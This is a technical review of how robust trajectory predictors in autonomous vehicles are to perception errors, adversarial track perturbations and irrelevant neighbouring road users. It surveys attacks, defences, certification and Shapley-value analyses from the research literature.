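*Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), by contrast, shows crowded scenes in which a predictor clearly got worse when a real tracker switched identities. Both findings can be right, because the seven systems that Xu and colleagues tested each made only 2 to 79 identity switches, compared with thousands of missed detections. Switches could therefore be harmful where they occur and still have little effect on the average.

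Some systems train perception and forecasting together, partly so that the forecaster can adapt to imperfect detections. A comparison of one such system, UniAD, with LaPred showed no clear benefit. Both used UniAD's detections and made five forecasts per vehicle. UniAD had a worse mAPf (0.094 against 0.123), but its forecasts for detected vehicles were more accurate, with a minADE of 2.07 m against 2.68 m.

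These systems date from 2023 or earlier, and newer detectors may miss fewer vehicles. But the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) says most benchmarks still assume curated tracks, and warns that their scores may not reflect performance on the road.

### Why random noise can look harmless

Independent position errors partly cancel when a predictor uses several time steps, but errors that change steadily do not. Suppose a car emerges from behind a truck, and the detector places the centre of its box 1 m too far forward because only the front is visible. As the rest of the car comes into view over the next second, the error shrinks steadily to zero. The car therefore appears to move 1 m/s slower than it really does, and fitting a line through all 11 positions from that second gives the same wrong speed.

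The errors in this example have a standard deviation of 0.32 m around their average. Independent noise of that size would give the fitted line a typical speed error of 0.30 m/s. After eight seconds, the forecast would be off by 2.4 m, compared with 8 m for the steady error. Independent noise does less harm than the steady error only if the model averages it out. A predictor that uses only the last two positions does not, so the noise would give it a speed error of about 4.5 m/s.

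A steady error is also easier to mistake for a real manoeuvre than random jitter is, because no manoeuvre looks like jitter. For example, a car whose track drifts 1 m sideways in a second looks like it is starting to change lanes. In the extreme case, someone deliberately chooses the shift that causes the largest prediction error.

Errors can also be correlated between vehicles. If the AV's estimate of its own heading is wrong by 1°, a car 50 m away appears almost 0.9 m out of place on the map, and so do the cars near it. Comparing the cars with one another would not reveal the mistake. Detection failures also tend to occur in crowded scenes, where vehicles hide one another and drivers have the most reason to react to their neighbours.

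Xu and colleagues describe the errors of real perception systems as highly correlated, but they did not compare correlated and independent errors of the same size. Their closest test was to retrain LaPred with random position errors in about 30% of its training input. This barely helped with real tracks. LaPred's mAPf fell from 0.317 to 0.310 on VoxelNext's output, and rose by less than 0.01 on the output of UniAD and MUTR3D. Training on each system's actual output helped a little more, but the largest gain was 0.022. This suggests that random shifts are a poor imitation of real tracking errors, but the evidence is weak, because retraining cannot make LaPred forecast a vehicle that the detector missed.

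## Perturbations chosen to cause the largest error

Random noise shows how a predictor copes with typical tracking errors. A worst-case test searches for the most damaging one. Among all the small, physically possible changes to a vehicle's past track, it looks for the change that makes the forecast as wrong as possible. Write X for the recorded tracks, δ for the change, C for the set of allowed changes, M for the predictor and Y for the true path. The worst-case error is

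$$E_{\text{worst}}=\max_{\delta\in C}\ d\bigl(M(X+\delta),\,Y\bigr)$$

where d is an error measure such as the average distance. A random-noise test takes the average over δ instead of the maximum.

The result depends heavily on C, the set of allowed changes. If C is too loose, the search returns tracks that no car could drive, or tracks that belong to a different manoeuvre, for which Y is no longer the right answer. The search may also miss the worst change in C, so the largest error it finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case error. Finding only small errors therefore doesn't prove that a predictor is robust.

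In most of this work, the target agent is another vehicle near the AV, and the search changes that vehicle's own history. The deletion tests changed only the context agents, so the two kinds of test mostly probe different parts of a model.

### The searches of 2022

*On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) tested three predictors on 100 scenes from each of three datasets. Apolloscape and nuScenes cover city driving, and NGSIM covers highways. FQA and GRIP++ forecast a single trajectory. Trajectron++ forecasts several, but the study scored only the most probable one.

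The perturbations could move each position by at most 1 m, which roughly keeps a car inside its lane if it started in the middle. The car's speed, acceleration and rate of change of acceleration also had to stay within three standard deviations of the dataset's average.

Across models and datasets, the average error rose by 167% and the error at the final position by 150%. In 62% of searches, the forecast deviated by an average of more than 1.85 m, half a lane width, over its length. Tighter limits reduced the effect. On Apolloscape, the average error rose by 239% with the 1 m limit and by 86% with a 0.2 m limit. It rose by 142% when one altered track had to mislead every forecast made over three seconds, a more realistic test because a car constantly updates its forecasts.

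Trajectron++ was the most accurate model on unaltered Apolloscape tracks, with an error of 1.31 m compared with 2.37 m for FQA. Under the worst changes found, its error rose to 7.11 m, while FQA's rose to 5.64 m. Zhang and colleagues attribute FQA's smaller error under these changes to its reliance on the last two positions, which makes changes to earlier positions ineffective. The same reliance would make a predictor more vulnerable to independent random noise.

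In one example, a car drives alongside the AV. Moving its past positions by at most 0.5 m raised the forecast's average deviation to the left from 0.18 m to 1.27 m, so the car seemed to be changing lanes in front of the AV. Under the planning rules of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, the AV would then brake at 12 m/s², above the software's limit for normal driving and harder than most cars can brake. The researchers also ran Apollo in a simulator and produced a false lane change there, and the AV braked. In both cases, a following car could hit the AV from behind.

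### Keeping the altered track drivable

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) argued in *AdvDO* that limits taken from a dataset allow physically impossible trajectories. They noted that the highest acceleration in nuScenes is over 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can reach. That example doesn't apply to Zhang and colleagues, whose limit for forward acceleration in nuScenes was only 2.55 m/s².

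The objection is stronger for steering. The same limits allowed a sideways acceleration of up to 0.94 m/s². A car moving at 1 m/s stays below that even in a turn of 1.1 m radius, which is far tighter than an ordinary car can make. When Cao and colleagues reran the earlier search, 9–14% of the tracks it produced curved too sharply.

AdvDO avoids this by searching over acceleration and steering instead of positions. It uses a simple model of how a car moves to turn each candidate into a track. The search also keeps the track within about 1 m of the original and away from other vehicles. Five licensed drivers looked at 50 of the resulting tracks and, on average, judged that about two broke traffic rules.

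The table shows results for two predictors on 150 nuScenes scenes, before and after the change. The planning-aware error gives more weight to forecasts that would alter the AV's plan.

| Predictor | Average error | Miss rate | Forecasts leaving the road | Planning-aware error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 → 3.39 m | 28.2% → 44.0% | 4.7% → 10.4% | 1.38 → 2.05 |
| AgentFormer without map | 2.20 → 3.81 m | 35.0% → 49.8% | 7.3% → 13.3% | 1.46 → 2.24 |
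| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 → 3.20 m | 35.1% → 57.2% | 7.9% → 15.9% | 1.42 → 2.11 |
| Trajectron++ without map | 2.10 → 3.58 m | 41.1% → 76.8% | 9.6% → 17.8% | 1.76 → 2.46 |

Cao and colleagues summarise the increases in error as more than 50% for standard scores and 37% for planning-aware ones. In their table, the average error rises by 70–85% and its planning-aware version by 40–53%. The smaller planning-aware increases suggest that some of the extra error fell on vehicles that hardly affected the AV's plan.

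With the steering limits corrected, the earlier search raised the average error by at most about 3%. AdvDO found large errors under similar limits, so relying on the earlier search alone would overestimate how robust these predictors are.

AdvDO increased prediction error less when it could change only the car's earlier path, leaving its position and motion at the start of the forecast as recorded. Under this restriction, AgentFormer's error with a map rose to 2.23 m instead of 3.39 m. Most of the added error therefore came from changing the car's position and motion at the start of the forecast, and a car that starts differently might really take a different path.

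### Effects on the forecasts of other vehicles

These searches provide much less evidence about context agents. When Zhang and colleagues removed half or all of the other road users from Apolloscape scenes, the error under attack stayed about the same, so nearly all of it came from the target's own track.

Cao and colleagues also measured forecast error for vehicles whose tracks had not changed, which averaged 2.03 m for AgentFormer and 1.98 m for Trajectron++. If the versions with a map are the right comparison, these are rises of 11% and 5%, against 85% and 70% for the altered vehicle's own forecast. The study doesn't make clear how far the search for perturbations was also designed to increase the neighbours' errors. A change chosen only for that purpose could increase them more, so the worst-case effect of changing a context agent's track remains largely unmeasured.

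### Simulated crashes

Cao and colleagues then fed the erroneous forecasts to two planners. A rule-based planner, which keeps to the middle of its lane, collided in 26 of 150 scenes when it followed a single six-second plan and in 12 when it replanned every half second. A more flexible planner, which optimises its path and controls, collided in 10 scenes with a single plan and in 7 with replanning. It also left the drivable area in 43 and 23 scenes, respectively.

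Replanning roughly halved most of these crash counts, since a car that keeps updating its forecast can correct some mistakes. The remaining crashes are hard to interpret because the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths and could not react. If the AV braked for a lane change that was predicted but never happened, the car behind drove into it. Cao and colleagues also give no crash counts for the same planners in unaltered scenes, so it is unclear how many crashes the perturbation caused.

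### When the manoeuvre itself changes

Altering a car's past can change what it would do next, so the recorded future may no longer be the right standard for judging a forecast. Suppose a car turns left at a junction in the recording, and a search alters its past until the predictor forecasts that it will go straight. The search scores this as a large error, but if the altered track has the car moving too fast or too far to the right to make the turn, going straight is the correct forecast. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) raised this objection in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models via Future State Perturbation*. Deleting causal agents raises the same problem.

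To solve this, they search for a changed past and a changed future together. One sequence of accelerations and steering movements must produce both, and the changed future must stay within 0.9 m of the path the driver actually took. If the original was a left turn, the altered car must still be able to complete a left turn.

Trajectron++ was tested on 1,024 left turns from a driving simulator, forecasting 1.2 seconds ahead. Its average error was 0.115 m on unaltered tracks. Searching over accelerations and steering raised the error to 1.030 m when only the past was constrained, but to only 0.250 m when the future also had to fit. The extra constraint therefore removed about 85% of the increase in error. Part of this drop occurs because the constraint also forces smaller changes to the past. The error is still measured against the original path, so the remaining 0.250 m may include some error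 that does not come from a flaw in the predictor.

The older kinds of search produced errors of 3 to 4 m in the same test, but their tracks needed average accelerations above 30 m/s². The 2022 tracks may have been more realistic, because the implied acceleration depends on the time between samples. Moving one position by 0.1 m changes it by 20 m/s² when samples are 0.1 s apart, as in this test, but by only 0.8 m/s² when they are 0.5 s apart, as in nuScenes. Schumann and colleagues add that their data include collisions, which loosened the limits for the earlier method.

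They also searched for futures that end in a collision while the forecast still predicts no collision. About 72% of the altered tracks hit the AV, although the past positions had moved by only 2 to 3 cm on average and the forecasts were about as accurate as before when scored against the original path. A forecast can therefore miss a collision 1.2 seconds away. However, this is weak evidence about robustness, because no predictor can foresee a swerve that barely shows in the vehicle's past motion.

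### Training on worst cases, and what it costs

Adversarial training repeats the search during training and fits the model to the altered tracks, so that it minimises worst-case error instead of ordinary error. When Cao and colleagues trained AgentFormer this way, its miss rate under attack fell from 44.0% to 36.4%, but its miss rate on normal tracks rose from 28.2% to 35.1%. The gap between the two rates narrowed largely because the model became worse on normal tracks. The training would lower the overall miss rate only if nearly half of all tracks were adversarial.

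*Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports a much better trade-off between accuracy under attack and accuracy on normal tracks, using a refined version of the method. AgentFormer's error under attack fell by 46%, from 5.09 m to 2.73 m, while its error on normal tracks rose by 2.6%, from 1.86 m to 1.91 m. In a simulated test with a planner, the original model led to ten collisions under attack, and the retrained model led to none.

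Simpler defences achieved less. Zhang and colleagues trained predictors on randomly perturbed tracks and smoothed all tracks with a moving average. Together, these steps cut the error under attack by 26% but raised the error without an attack by 11%.

Randomised smoothing can work without retraining. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the predictor on each noisy copy and averages the forecasts:

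$$\bar{M}(X)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}M(X+\varepsilon_i)$$

A change tuned to one exact input loses some of its effect when the model's predictions are averaged over many nearby inputs. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*. They averaged over 20 randomly altered copies of each input and used the attack that also constrains the future. The table gives the average error under changes of up to 0.5 m, for the setting they highlight for each model.

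| Predictor | Dataset | Normal tracks, before → after smoothing | Under attack, before → after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | left turns, simulator | 0.473 → 0.471 m | 0.844 → 0.833 m |
| ADAPT | left turns, simulator | 1.169 → 1.164 m | 2.262 → 1.558 m |
| Trajectron++ | German roundabouts | 0.116 → 0.341 m | 5.562 → 1.610 m |
| ADAPT | German roundabouts | 0.537 → 0.494 m | 0.654 → 0.552 m |

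The abstract's claim that smoothing doesn't compromise accuracy in normal conditions holds for three rows, but on the roundabouts smoothing nearly tripled the normal error of Trajectron++, and no tested setting brought that error below 0.300 m. This was also the only case in which the attack severely increased the error without smoothing. In the first row, smoothing didn't reduce normal accuracy, but it gave almost no protection against the attack.

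The roundabout result also complicates the 2025 finding. Constraining the future left only a modest error on left turns, but the same kind of attack raised Trajectron++'s error nearly fiftyfold on roundabouts. The error of ADAPT, which was much less accurate on normal tracks, barely changed.

Averaging multimodal forecasts can also produce a path that nobody intends to drive. If the model predicts a left turn for half the noisy copies and a right turn for the other half, the average runs straight between them. This average can still score well, because its distance from the true path is never more than the average distance of the individual predictions.

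### What a certificate guarantees

A defence that withstands one search for harmful perturbations may fail against a better search. A certificate is a proof that no change up to a given size, however it is found, can push the output beyond a stated limit. In *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024) obtained such limits for pedestrian forecasts by smoothing, taking the median of the predictions for many noisy copies of the input.

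If the noise has standard deviation σ, a change to the input of total size R cannot move the median forecast beyond the Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ) quantiles of the noisy forecasts, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When R equals σ, these are roughly the 16th and 84th percentiles. If the forecasts at those percentiles place a pedestrian 3.0 m and 3.8 m along the pavement, no change of that size can move the median outside this range. More noise tightens the limits, but the forecast loses detail from the input, and with unlimited noise it would not depend on the input at all.

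Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, certify something different, namely that a forecast stays within a distance s of the true path. Let p be a cautious estimate of the probability that it does so when the input is noisy. The certified radius is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.4 m and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.51 m.

A set of trajectories can have a weaker or a stronger guarantee. The weaker one, which Bahari and colleagues also provide, covers only the trajectory closest to the true path and, like minADE, ignores the rest. The stronger one covers the whole set, although in practice it requires only confidence that at least 99% of the trajectories are within s.

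On one pedestrian's track, with s = 2 m, Trajectron++ and another model, MID, had a certified radius of 0.73 m for the whole set, about the largest the test could certify with 1,000 noisy copies. AgentFormer and a fourth model, MemoNet, had no certificate until s reached 3 m. Models that deliberately predict varied paths are bound to do poorly on this test, as they do on label robustness in *TrajPAC*. An average error of 2 m is also a loose limit for predicting whether someone will step off the kerb.

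The certified radius limits the total change over all positions, calculated as the square root of the summed squares, so each position can shift by less when several change. If the change is spread evenly over eight past positions, a radius of 0.73 m lets each one shift by 0.26 m. The radius also covers the neighbours' tracks, and if four neighbours shift by the same amount as the pedestrian, each position can move by only 0.12 m. The certificate covers small shifts of context agents, which the 2022 searches largely left out, but not the deletion of an agent.

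The guarantee also weakens as the change approaches the radius R. For a change of size r, a noisy forecast remains within s with probability at least Φ((R − r)/σ). In the example, where σ was 0.3 m, this lower bound is 89% at half the radius and 50% at the full radius. The proof doesn't ensure that the single trajectory chosen to represent the set stays within s.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues need the true path to calculate the radius, so their certificates can be used to evaluate a predictor on recorded data but not to guarantee a forecast while the car is driving. The effect of the noise on accuracy depends on the model. With the strongest noise on the data measured in metres, MemoNet's best-of-20 error rose from 0.21 m to 0.59 m, while those of Trajectron++ and MID fell slightly.

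### How close ordinary errors come to the worst case

A successful search proves that a damaging track exists, but not how often similar tracks occur. For images, random noise almost never resembles the worst change, which is one direction in a space of perhaps 100,000 dimensions. A track has far fewer dimensions. Apolloscape gives a predictor six past positions, or 12 coordinates. If the predictor's error responded roughly linearly to small changes, a random change would typically have 1/√12, or 29%, of the effect of the worst change of the same total size, and about 8% of random changes would have at least half the effect. Real predictors are not linear, but random changes probably resemble the worst case more often for tracks than for images.

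Some real tracking errors drift steadily instead of varying randomly, which can do more harm, so the 86% rise with a limit of only 0.2 m is worrying. However, Zhang and colleagues found that their damaging tracks often changed acceleration abruptly, which a slow drift doesn't do.

They argue that such tracks can occur naturally, because some normal tracks show similar changes in acceleration. Their detector, which looks for this pattern, caught 88% of adversarial tracks but also flagged 27% of normal ones. That is weak evidence that normal tracks mislead predictors as much, since a track can have uneven acceleration without the particular pattern that misleads a predictor. The crash counts from *AdvDO* also assume that a vehicle has driven a track chosen to mislead the AV. Estimating a crash rate from them would require knowing how often trackers or drivers produce tracks that are nearly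 as bad, which none of these studies measured.

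## Why predictors react to vehicles that should not matter

Roelofs and colleagues suggest four reasons why a forecast changes when irrelevant vehicles are removed from the input. The model may have overfitted, learning patterns that hold only in its training scenes. Its training data may contain few nearly empty roads. It may use other cars to work out where the road is. Finally, a small change in the input may alter which manoeuvres appear among the six trajectories it predicts. These hypotheses have some early evidence, and several could be true at once. Later researchers instead measured how much each neighbouring vehicle helps or harms a forecast.

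### Overfitting

Suppose that in a few training scenes, drivers happened to turn left whenever a distant car park held eleven cars. A large network can learn that pattern and apply it on a new street, where the number of parked cars is irrelevant to where drivers turn. Deleting the parked cars then changes the forecast.

Roelofs and colleagues write that overfitted models react more to the deletion of non-causal agents. Their direct evidence is a single scene in which the overtrained MultiPath++ network forecast needless slowing after such agents were deleted, and they show only the most probable trajectory. Computing Abs(Δ) over the whole validation set at both 210,000 and one million training steps would have been a much stronger test.

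MultiPath++ also became less sensitive with more training data, which is consistent with overfitting. But larger datasets contain more scenes with few vehicles, so the result could instead mean that the smaller training sets had too few of them.

Overfitting can't explain a predictor's reliance on patterns that also hold outside the training data. For example, a model may use parked cars to locate the lane. Parked cars also line the kerb in the validation scenes, so the model will score well in validation. More training data of the same kind won't discourage this reliance, which shows only when someone removes the parked cars.

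### Scenes emptier than those in training

The main deletion test may leave only a handful of agents on a map of a large junction that is busy in most recordings. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that such combinations of map and agents are rare in training, but they don't report how rare.

Their evidence is that models react more when more agents are removed, but many small reactions would add up to the same effect, whether or not the final scene looked unusual. An unfamiliar, emptier scene can't explain why the models also reacted in the milder test, which leaves the scene crowded, but it may explain some of the extra change in the main test.

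### Cars as a substitute for the map

Predictors may react to vehicles that should not matter because they use them as clues to the road layout. A row of parked cars shows where the kerb is, and a car crossing ahead shows that there is a side road. All the models in the deletion tests received a detailed map and didn't need these clues, but their training didn't penalise using them. Roelofs and colleagues base this explanation on scenes where deleting vehicles led a model to predict trajectories that ignored the road layout.

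Other work confirms that predictors can neglect the map. In *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021) bent the road ahead of the target vehicle in recorded scenes and searched for the bends that predictors handled worst. In the original scenes, at most 2% of each predictor's forecasts left the road at any point. In the altered scenes, the share was 66% for LaneGCN, 63% for WIMP and 82% for DATF. A simple rule-based model that follows the lane centre stayed on the road, so the bends were drivable.

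Bahari and colleagues bent the tracks of the surrounding vehicles along with the road. Any car in the bend still showed where the road went, but the predicted trajectories often left the road. Bahari and colleagues speculate that in most training scenes the target vehicle's own past reveals where it will go, so the models learn little about using the map. If so, the models mainly use the target's past in place of the map and rely less on neighbouring vehicles.

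Neighbours also seem to be a poor substitute for a map when a model has none. An attention-based predictor in *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving based on Multi-Head Attention* (2020) did badly on both accuracy and staying on the road when surrounding agents were its only context. *MFTraj* (2024) describes a map-free model that seems to pick up the road layout, but the evidence is a set of example pictures, and the model could have inferred the layout from the target's own past motion rather than from its neighbours.

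Deleting static agents tests this explanation more directly. If models infer where the road is from parked cars, removing those cars should make their forecasts worse. Forecasts got only slightly worse for MultiPath++ and Wayformer and no worse for SceneTransformer, even though SceneTransformer produced the implausibly wide right turn that Roelofs and colleagues cite as an example. Models may use parked cars this way in some scenes, but this is unlikely to be the main reason for their average sensitivity.

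### Manoeuvres that drop out of the forecast

The other explanation is that a model's trajectories are not guaranteed to cover every plausible manoeuvre. None of the models has a trajectory reserved for turning right or driving straight. Each learns from the data how to spread its trajectories, so all six may go straight at different speeds. Roelofs and colleagues found that some of the largest failures came from deletions that changed which manoeuvres the forecast contained.

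The training method encourages this, as Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*. Many predictors first generate 64 candidate trajectories and then reduce them to five or six. Let $C_k$ be the set of $N_k$ training examples for which candidate k was closest to the true path, and $y_i$ the true path in example i. Because winner-take-all training adjusts only the closest candidate, the best position for candidate k is the average of those paths:

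$$\hat{y}_k=\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i\in C_k} y_i$$

K-means clustering, a standard method for dividing data into groups, uses the same rule. It tends to split one large group into many pieces, and here the rule splits one manoeuvre into many candidates, each with a small share of the probability.

When a predictor keeps only its most probable candidate trajectories, a modest change in its probability estimates can replace the entire forecast. Suppose a model assigns 40% to turning right, split evenly over eight candidates, and 60% to going straight, split evenly over ten. Each right turn gets 5% and each straight path gets 6%, so if the model keeps the six most probable candidates, all six go straight. If deleting a distant car moves 12 percentage points from going straight to turning right, each right turn gets 6.5% and each straight path gets 4.8%, so all six turn right.

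Wu and colleagues show that the probabilities of single candidates are a poor guide. On nuScenes, minADE was 3.30 m when they kept Wayformer's five most probable candidates and 1.44 m when they merged all 64 into five clusters. On Waymo data, merging similarly lowered minADE from 4.14 m to 2.03 m, but it raised the miss rate from 69.5% to 75.7%.

They also claim that small perturbations can change which candidate is closest to the true path, but their main experiments use unaltered scenes. And the published versions of MultiPath++ and Wayformer merge their candidates, which should make them less prone to the sudden switch in the example. The evidence for this explanation is therefore still mainly the failures that Roelofs and colleagues inspected.

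Losing a manoeuvre explains how a small change inside the predictor becomes a large error, but not why an irrelevant car caused that change. Overfitting or reliance on parked cars could explain why.

The table lists experiments that would help tell the explanations apart. Roelofs and colleagues did not run them.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Delete parked cars from training scenes and from validation scenes | The error rises consistently in training scenes but moves either way in validation scenes |
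| Sparse scenes | Replace each deleted car with an irrelevant one from another recording | Most of the reaction disappears |
| Map substitute | Move parked cars a few metres further from the road and leave the map alone | The forecasts shift with the cars |
| Lost manoeuvres | Compare all 64 candidates before and after a deletion | The candidates barely move, but the final six change |

### Measuring what each neighbour contributes

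Deleting a group of cars doesn't show which of them mattered, and deleting one at a time can mislead when several have the same effect. Shapley values, a method from game theory, avoid both problems by averaging over subsets of agents. Let N be the set of n agents and v(S) the forecast error when the model receives only the agents in S. The Shapley value of agent i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

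The fraction weights each subset by how often it comes before agent i when the agents join the scene in random order. Since v is an error, a negative value means that including agent i improves the prediction.

Suppose a scene has two context agents, a pedestrian and a parked van.

| Agents the model receives | Forecast error |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2.0 m |
| Pedestrian only | 1.0 m |
| Van only | 1.6 m |
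| Both | 1.2 m |

The error falls by 1.0 m if the pedestrian joins first and by 0.4 m if the pedestrian joins after the van, so the pedestrian's Shapley value is the average, −0.7 m. The van lowers the error by 0.4 m if it joins first and raises it by 0.2 m if it joins second, so its value is −0.1 m. The two values add up to −0.8 m, the total change from an empty scene to the full one.

The van has a helpful Shapley value, but removing it from the full scene would improve the forecast. Keeping only agents with helpful Shapley values therefore doesn't always give the most accurate forecast.

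An exact calculation needs the error for every subset of agents, which takes about 17 million forecasts for a scene with 24 agents. Researchers usually estimate the values from a random sample of orderings instead.

### Datasets in which neighbours add little

Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) were the first to apply this method to trajectory predictors, in *You Mostly Walk Alone*. They treated the target's own past as one more input and removed it by replacing it with a motionless track. They took the contribution of the most helpful neighbour in each scene and averaged it over all scenes. They also added random agents from other times or places, which a good model should ignore.

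On two collections of mostly pedestrian scenes and on nuScenes, the target's past contributed by far the most to the predictions. The most helpful neighbour contributed almost nothing, about as much as a random agent. Removing all neighbours left the error of Trajectron++ on nuScenes unchanged at 0.49 m.

Results on professional basketball suggest that the models can learn interactions when the data contain enough of them, although Makansi and colleagues, who report these results, conclude that the models are unable to reason about interactions. Removing the other players and the ball raised the error of Trajectron++ by 36%, and that of a version with a stronger interaction stage by 57%. Real players also contributed clearly more than random ones.

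This probably explains much of the difference from later results. The Waymo scenes are weighted toward interactions, and when Jost and colleagues removed context agents, their Waymo models lost much more accuracy than their nuScenes models.

Neighbours that add little accuracy on average can still change individual forecasts, because the gains and losses cancel out. The basketball data also allow a small check of the sparse-scene explanation. Makansi and colleagues compared removing a player with replacing that player by a random one from another game, and the contributions hardly differed. Because a game always has ten players, removing one made the scene more unusual than replacing one. Having fewer players in the scene therefore seems to have mattered little, although basketball may be a poor guide to traffic.

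### Helpful and harmful neighbours

Jost and colleagues used Shapley values based on negative log-likelihood to look for both helpful and harmful neighbours. Their insertion test starts with no neighbours and adds them one by one, from the most helpful to the most harmful. The error falls and then rises, whereas it would fall and then level off if every neighbour were useful or irrelevant.

The errors given earlier, with no context agents, with only the helpful ones, and with all of them, are three points on this curve. Adding the harmful agents cancels more than half of the improvement in minADE for QEANet, but very little of it for MTR.

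Jost and colleagues call the harmful neighbours "confounding agents", which is confusing because "confounder" has a different meaning in statistics. There, it is a common cause of two things that makes one seem to influence the other. For example, if a red light stops both the target and the car in the next lane, the light is the confounder and the car is merely correlated with the target. Jost and colleagues instead use "confounding agent" for any agent with a harmful Shapley value, including a pedestrian who really did influence the driver.

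Makansi and colleagues point out that a helpful value suggests a causal influence only if no hidden confounder affects both agents. This condition often fails in traffic, because an obstruction that is neither mapped nor tracked can slow several cars at once.

### How much of the gain is hindsight

Jost and colleagues state that the selection relies on the true path, so the insertion test would produce a dip in error even if no neighbour carried any information. Suppose a scene has ten neighbours, and each raises or lowers the error by 2 cm with equal chance. On average, their combined effect is zero. But the true path reveals which five or so happened to lower the error. Adding those first cuts the error by about 10 cm, and adding the rest raises it by about 10 cm again.

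QEANet's error falls by 15.5 cm and then rises by 9.2 cm, so the neighbours reduce it by 6.3 cm overall. Only this net reduction does not depend on hindsight. Even so, it may overstate the benefit of neighbours, because the network was trained with neighbours in its input and is at a disadvantage in an empty scene. A version trained without neighbours might have a lower error on the same scene.

Even a perfect predictor would have "harmful" neighbours. Suppose that without information about a pedestrian, a driver seems equally likely to stop or drive on, and that with it the correct probability of stopping is 80%. The information is valuable, but in one scene out of five the driver drives on anyway, and the better forecast gets the worse score. The insertion test would classify the pedestrian as harmful in those scenes, although the predictor's 80% forecast was correct.

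Two features of the results fit a large hindsight effect. First, the dip is deeper on negative log-likelihood, the score used to select the agents. On that score, the harmful agents undo about two thirds of the benefit for QEANet and three quarters for LAformer, compared with 59% and 46% on minADE. This difference may also arise because negative log-likelihood heavily penalises confident mistakes. Second, many agents count as harmful, as would happen by chance or with a perfect predictor.

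MTR's tiny gap shows that hindsight doesn't always produce a large gain in minADE. However, Jost and colleagues selected by negative log-likelihood, which they don't report for the Waymo models, so it is unclear whether the gap is also small on that score.

In the insertion test, the harmful agents did much less damage in QEANet's training scenes than in the validation scenes. Overfitting can explain this difference, but hindsight can't easily do so because it was available in both cases. In a training scene, the network has learned to connect the neighbours' tracks with the path that the driver took, so most neighbours push the forecast towards that path. In a new scene, the same learned connections push the forecast in more or less arbitrary directions. The QEANet result is better evidence of overfitting than the single MultiPath++ scene because it covers a whole dataset.

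Despite the contrast, much of the dip in the validation scenes could still come from choosing neighbours in hindsight. If the connections there are arbitrary, whether a neighbour helps is largely luck, and selecting the ones that happened to help will always make the results look good.

### Disagreement between training runs

Jost and colleagues then tested whether the same neighbours help each time. They estimated Shapley values five times for one trained QEANet network, with different random seeds for forecasting. Most agents were consistently helpful or consistently harmful. The team repeated the comparison with five networks that had the same design and training data but different random seeds during training. Whether an agent was labelled helpful or harmful varied between these networks almost as much as if the labels were random.

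If each network's labels were decided by coin toss, all five networks would agree on only one agent in 16. Five copies of a perfect predictor would count the pedestrian in the earlier example as harmful in some scenes, but they would all agree on which scenes. Hindsight therefore can't explain the disagreement between the networks, so this disagreement is stronger evidence of a fault than the dip in the insertion test.

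If the agents that help one network are almost a random selection for another, choosing agents with the first network should bring the second little benefit. This suggests that most of the dip, QEANet's gain from keeping only helpful agents, is specific to one training run and one recorded path. Jost and colleagues could test this by selecting agents with four networks and measuring the error of the fifth. They give a random baseline for the agreement between networks but not for the insertion test.

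However, the agreement rate measures only whether an agent helps, not by how much. All the networks benefit from neighbours on average, so there may be a few agents with large, reliable effects among many with small, random ones. Agents can also be reliably harmful. The non-causal agents that harmed the forecasts of all five MTR networks raised the negative log-likelihood by more than 4 on average, which means the probability density given to the true path fell by a factor of more than 50. A few extreme scenes could dominate this average, though.

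Training runs also disagree outside trajectory prediction. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) reports that identical networks learn different features when only the random seed, the order of the training data or a similar setting changes. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) describes the same contrast as in QEANet. The importance of each input varied widely between five networks trained on data from online courses, but much less when the researchers repeated the explanation for one network. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that two classifiers can give the same answer for every input and still respond quite differently to small changes in almost any input.

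Some disagreement between networks may be harmless. If two cars ahead of the target brake together, either track is enough to predict that the target will brake. One network may learn to use the nearer car and another the farther one, with equal accuracy. The winner-take-all training described above may add to the differences, since *Hierarchical Light Transformer Ensembles for Multimodal Trajectory Forecasting* (2024) notes that its results depend on the random starting points of the trajectories. But duplicate information would only explain why an agent is more useful to one network than to another. It wouldn't easily explain why the same agent improves one network's predictions and worsens another's.

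MTR gives causal agents more weight than other agents, even though it often uses them badly. In the deletion test by Jost and colleagues, removing causal agents changed MTR's error far more than removing the others. They therefore go too far when they also conclude, from the weak match between helpful agents and the human labels, that MTR doesn't prioritise the agents that matter.

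## Training predictors to be less sensitive

A predictor that ignored every other road user would pass any test that deletes irrelevant vehicles, but its forecasts would be less accurate. Lower sensitivity is therefore an improvement only if the predictor remains accurate and still reacts to relevant road users.

### Deleting agents during training

Roelofs and colleagues randomly deleted context agents from MultiPath++'s training scenes and kept the recorded path as the correct prediction. A network that relies heavily on one agent does badly when that agent is missing, so this training favours forecasts that rely less on any single agent. They tried deletion probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, and 0.1 worked best.

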